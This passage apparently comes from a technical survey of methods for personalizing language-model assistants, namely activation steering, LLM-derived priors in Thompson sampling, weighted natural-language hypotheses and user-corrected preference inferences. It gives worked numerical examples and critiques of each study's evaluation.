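Changing a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text, can also personalize its replies without changing its parameters. In *UPSHIFT*, Wang, Lizhanhao and colleagues (2026) compared the activations for a model's first reply with those for the reply it gave after the user asked for changes. They averaged this difference over a user's conversations and added the average to the model's activations when it answered that user's later questions.

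The experiments used Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 32B, with 40 simulated users and topics that had not come up in the earlier conversations. A language model judged pairs of answers from each user's point of view. The best version of the method scored about 240 to 250 Elo points above the unsteered model, a lead that corresponds to winning about 80% of direct comparisons.

The unsteered model has no information about the user, so this is a gain over a no-history score. Wang and colleagues also tried differences taken from other users, a form of swapped history, and concluded that the benefit came from the user's own feedback. However, no real users took part. Language models played the users and judged the answers, using the same written profiles for both.

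### Model estimates as priors in Thompson sampling

Bayesian teaching improved Gemma's learning but weakened a default that suited real travellers. *Agentic-Priors* tested another design on individual users, in which the language model's assumptions are kept as an explicit prior and a separate program updates it.

Thompson sampling is a standard algorithm for making choices while learning. It stores a probability distribution for each unknown quantity, draws one value at random from each, and acts as if those values were true. It updates the distributions with the result and repeats. In the flight task, it would draw one of the users still on the Bayesian Assistant's list and recommend that user's favourite flight. After the traveller's first two choices, 14 of the 109 remaining users prefer cheaper flights, so about one time in eight the algorithm would act as if the traveller did too.

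These random draws are useful when a program learns only about the options it shows. If it always showed the option that looked best so far, it might never discover a better one. The flight task doesn't have this problem, because the user reveals their preferred flight whatever the assistant recommends.

Lee, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Priors for Thompson Sampling in Cold-Start Comment Recommendation*, tested the combination on Naver Webtoon, an online comics platform that shows readers' comments to interest other people in a comic. GPT-4.1 first read each comment and estimated the probability m that someone would click on it. The program turned this estimate into a beta distribution, which describes uncertainty about a probability with two numbers:

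α = 1 + 40m  and  β = 1 + 40(1 − m)

The average of the distribution is α ÷ (α + β). Every click adds 1 to α, and every showing without a click adds 1 to β, so GPT-4.1's estimate carries as much weight as 40 showings. If m is 0.2, α is 9 and β is 33, and the average is 21%. If the platform then shows the comment 40 times and gets two clicks, α rises to 11, β rises to 71, and the average falls to 13%. With a uniform prior, where α and β both start at 1, the same clicks would give an average of 7%.

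The prior in this example is much too optimistic, as were the real ones. The prompt gave 10% to 30% as the range for typical comments, but people clicked on fewer than 2% of the comments they saw. Estimates that are too high for every comment can still rank the comments usefully, but a strong prior takes many showings to correct.

Lee and colleagues compared three priors over four weeks in March and April 2026, testing each on about 595,000 users. The first was uniform. The second added GPT-4.1's guesses about how a comment would appeal to men and to women. The third favoured comments that conveyed what was distinctive about the comic. The table shows how each model-based prior changed the click rate relative to the uniform one.

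| Earlier showings of the comment | Prior with gender appeal | Prior with the comic's character |
|---|---|---|
| 10–49 | +9.5% | +7.8% |
| 200 or more | +3.1% | −4.2% |
| All comments | +1.5% (could be chance) | −5.7% |

Neither prior clearly helped with comments shown fewer than ten times. The priors helped most when the program had a little evidence, and one of them did harm once there was a lot of evidence.

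The program updated its probabilities separately for eight groups defined by gender and age, so it pooled all its evidence about two women in the same age group. The test therefore doesn't show that it learned about individuals. All three versions also learned from clicks, so comparing them measures the value of a better default. Lee and colleagues don't report a version without feedback, which could have served as a no-history score.

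### Competing hypotheses in words

A list of 624 possible users works for flights with four features, but not for open-ended conversations. *HyperTrace* (Shen, Mao and colleagues, 2026) replaces the list with five weighted hypotheses about the user in ordinary language, such as "prefers concise implementation details". GPT-5 writes the hypotheses and revises them as the conversation continues.

When the user picks one of several answers, GPT-5 scores every answer as someone with the first hypothesis's preferences would, then does the same for the other hypotheses. The program converts the scores U into the probability that such a person would pick answer i:

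P(i) = exp(Uᵢ) ÷ Σⱼ exp(Uⱼ)

It multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability of the answer the user picked, then rescales the weights to add up to one. This is Bayes' rule, with the likelihood computed from the language model's scores. Suppose two hypotheses have equal weights and the user picks the shorter of two answers. Under "wants short answers", the short answer scores 4 and the long one 3, which gives the user's choice a probability of 73%. Under "wants detail", the scores are 2 and 4, and the probability is 12%. The weight of the first hypothesis rises from 50% to 86%. The second keeps the remaining 14%, so one odd choice can't rule it out permanently, as it can in the Bayesian Assistant.

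HyperTrace also drops hypotheses with little support, merges those that are nearly the same, and stores the rest for later conversations. It skips turns that reveal little about preferences, which made up 49% of turns in PRISM, a collection of real people's choices between chatbot answers.

On 50 PRISM users, HyperTrace predicted 61.4% of choices correctly after the first 20 turns. The best alternative, which had GPT-5 maintain a short summary of the user's preferences, reached 54.4%. On PersonaMem-v2, which has simulated users, the figures were 37.7% and 30.4%.

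Shen and colleagues also report that HyperTrace gained 22.1 points on PRISM over its first-turn accuracy. The later turns involve different questions, which may be easier, so the gain may not come entirely from using the user's history. On PersonaMem-v2, HyperTrace's gain implies that it started at about 22%, while the other methods that used GPT-5 started at 28% to 36%, even though none of them had any history yet. With 50 users, chance alone could produce differences of that size, and a low start makes the later gain look larger.

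A fairer test of accuracy without the user's history would use the same later questions but withhold all of the user's choices. The closest available test withheld 80% of them from a lighter version of HyperTrace, and accuracy fell only from 58.8% to 55.7%. Either a few choices give the method most of the information it can use, or much of its accuracy doesn't depend on the user's choices.

### Letting users correct the inferences

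When a user's choice has several possible explanations, an assistant could wait for more choices or show the user its conclusions and let them remove the wrong ones. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) tested the second approach with moral dilemmas and films.

The researchers had a language model suggest reasons for choosing one option over another, and condensed these into ten features for each topic, such as emotional depth or action for films. Participants made 20 choices between two options. After each choice, some participants saw three inferences about their preferences and could keep or remove each one. Others could adjust each inference on a five-step scale from wanting to skip something to loving it.

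The program then looked for the weights θ that minimize

misfit with the choices + (λ ÷ 2) × ‖θ‖² + (μ ÷ 2) × ‖θ − θ̄‖²

where ‖ ‖² means the sum of the squared weights. The second term pulls every weight towards zero, the assumption that the user has no preference. The third pulls the weights towards θ̄ (theta-bar), which summarizes the inferences that the user kept or corrected. λ (lambda) and μ (mu) set the strength of each pull. The user's own corrections thus do the work of a prior, in place of assumptions about typical people.

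The table shows how many points the corrections added to the program's accuracy on choices it had not used for fitting.

| Type of correction | Moral dilemmas | Films |
|---|---|---|
| Keep or remove | +4.5 | −0.7 (could be chance) |
| Move along a scale | +2.3 | +2.6 |

The corrections helped most after only a few choices, and the two versions became about equally accurate as choices accumulated. Using the ten named features also raised accuracy by itself, by 8.1 points for dilemmas and 6.8 for films, compared with using ten random combinations of the numbers that represent each option.

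These gains are measured against other programs that had also seen the participant's choices, not against a score obtained without any history. Without any choices or corrections, all the weights would be zero and the program could only guess. A rule that always predicted the more popular film would be harder to beat than guessing, but the main comparisons don't include one.

Participants also compared summaries of their preferences with and without their corrections. For films, those who could keep or remove inferences clearly preferred the corrected summary, even though their corrections had not made the predictions more accurate. Wojtowicz and colleagues found the same preference in every other group that made corrections. So people's approval of an assistant's description of their tastes is poor evidence that its recommendations suit them better.
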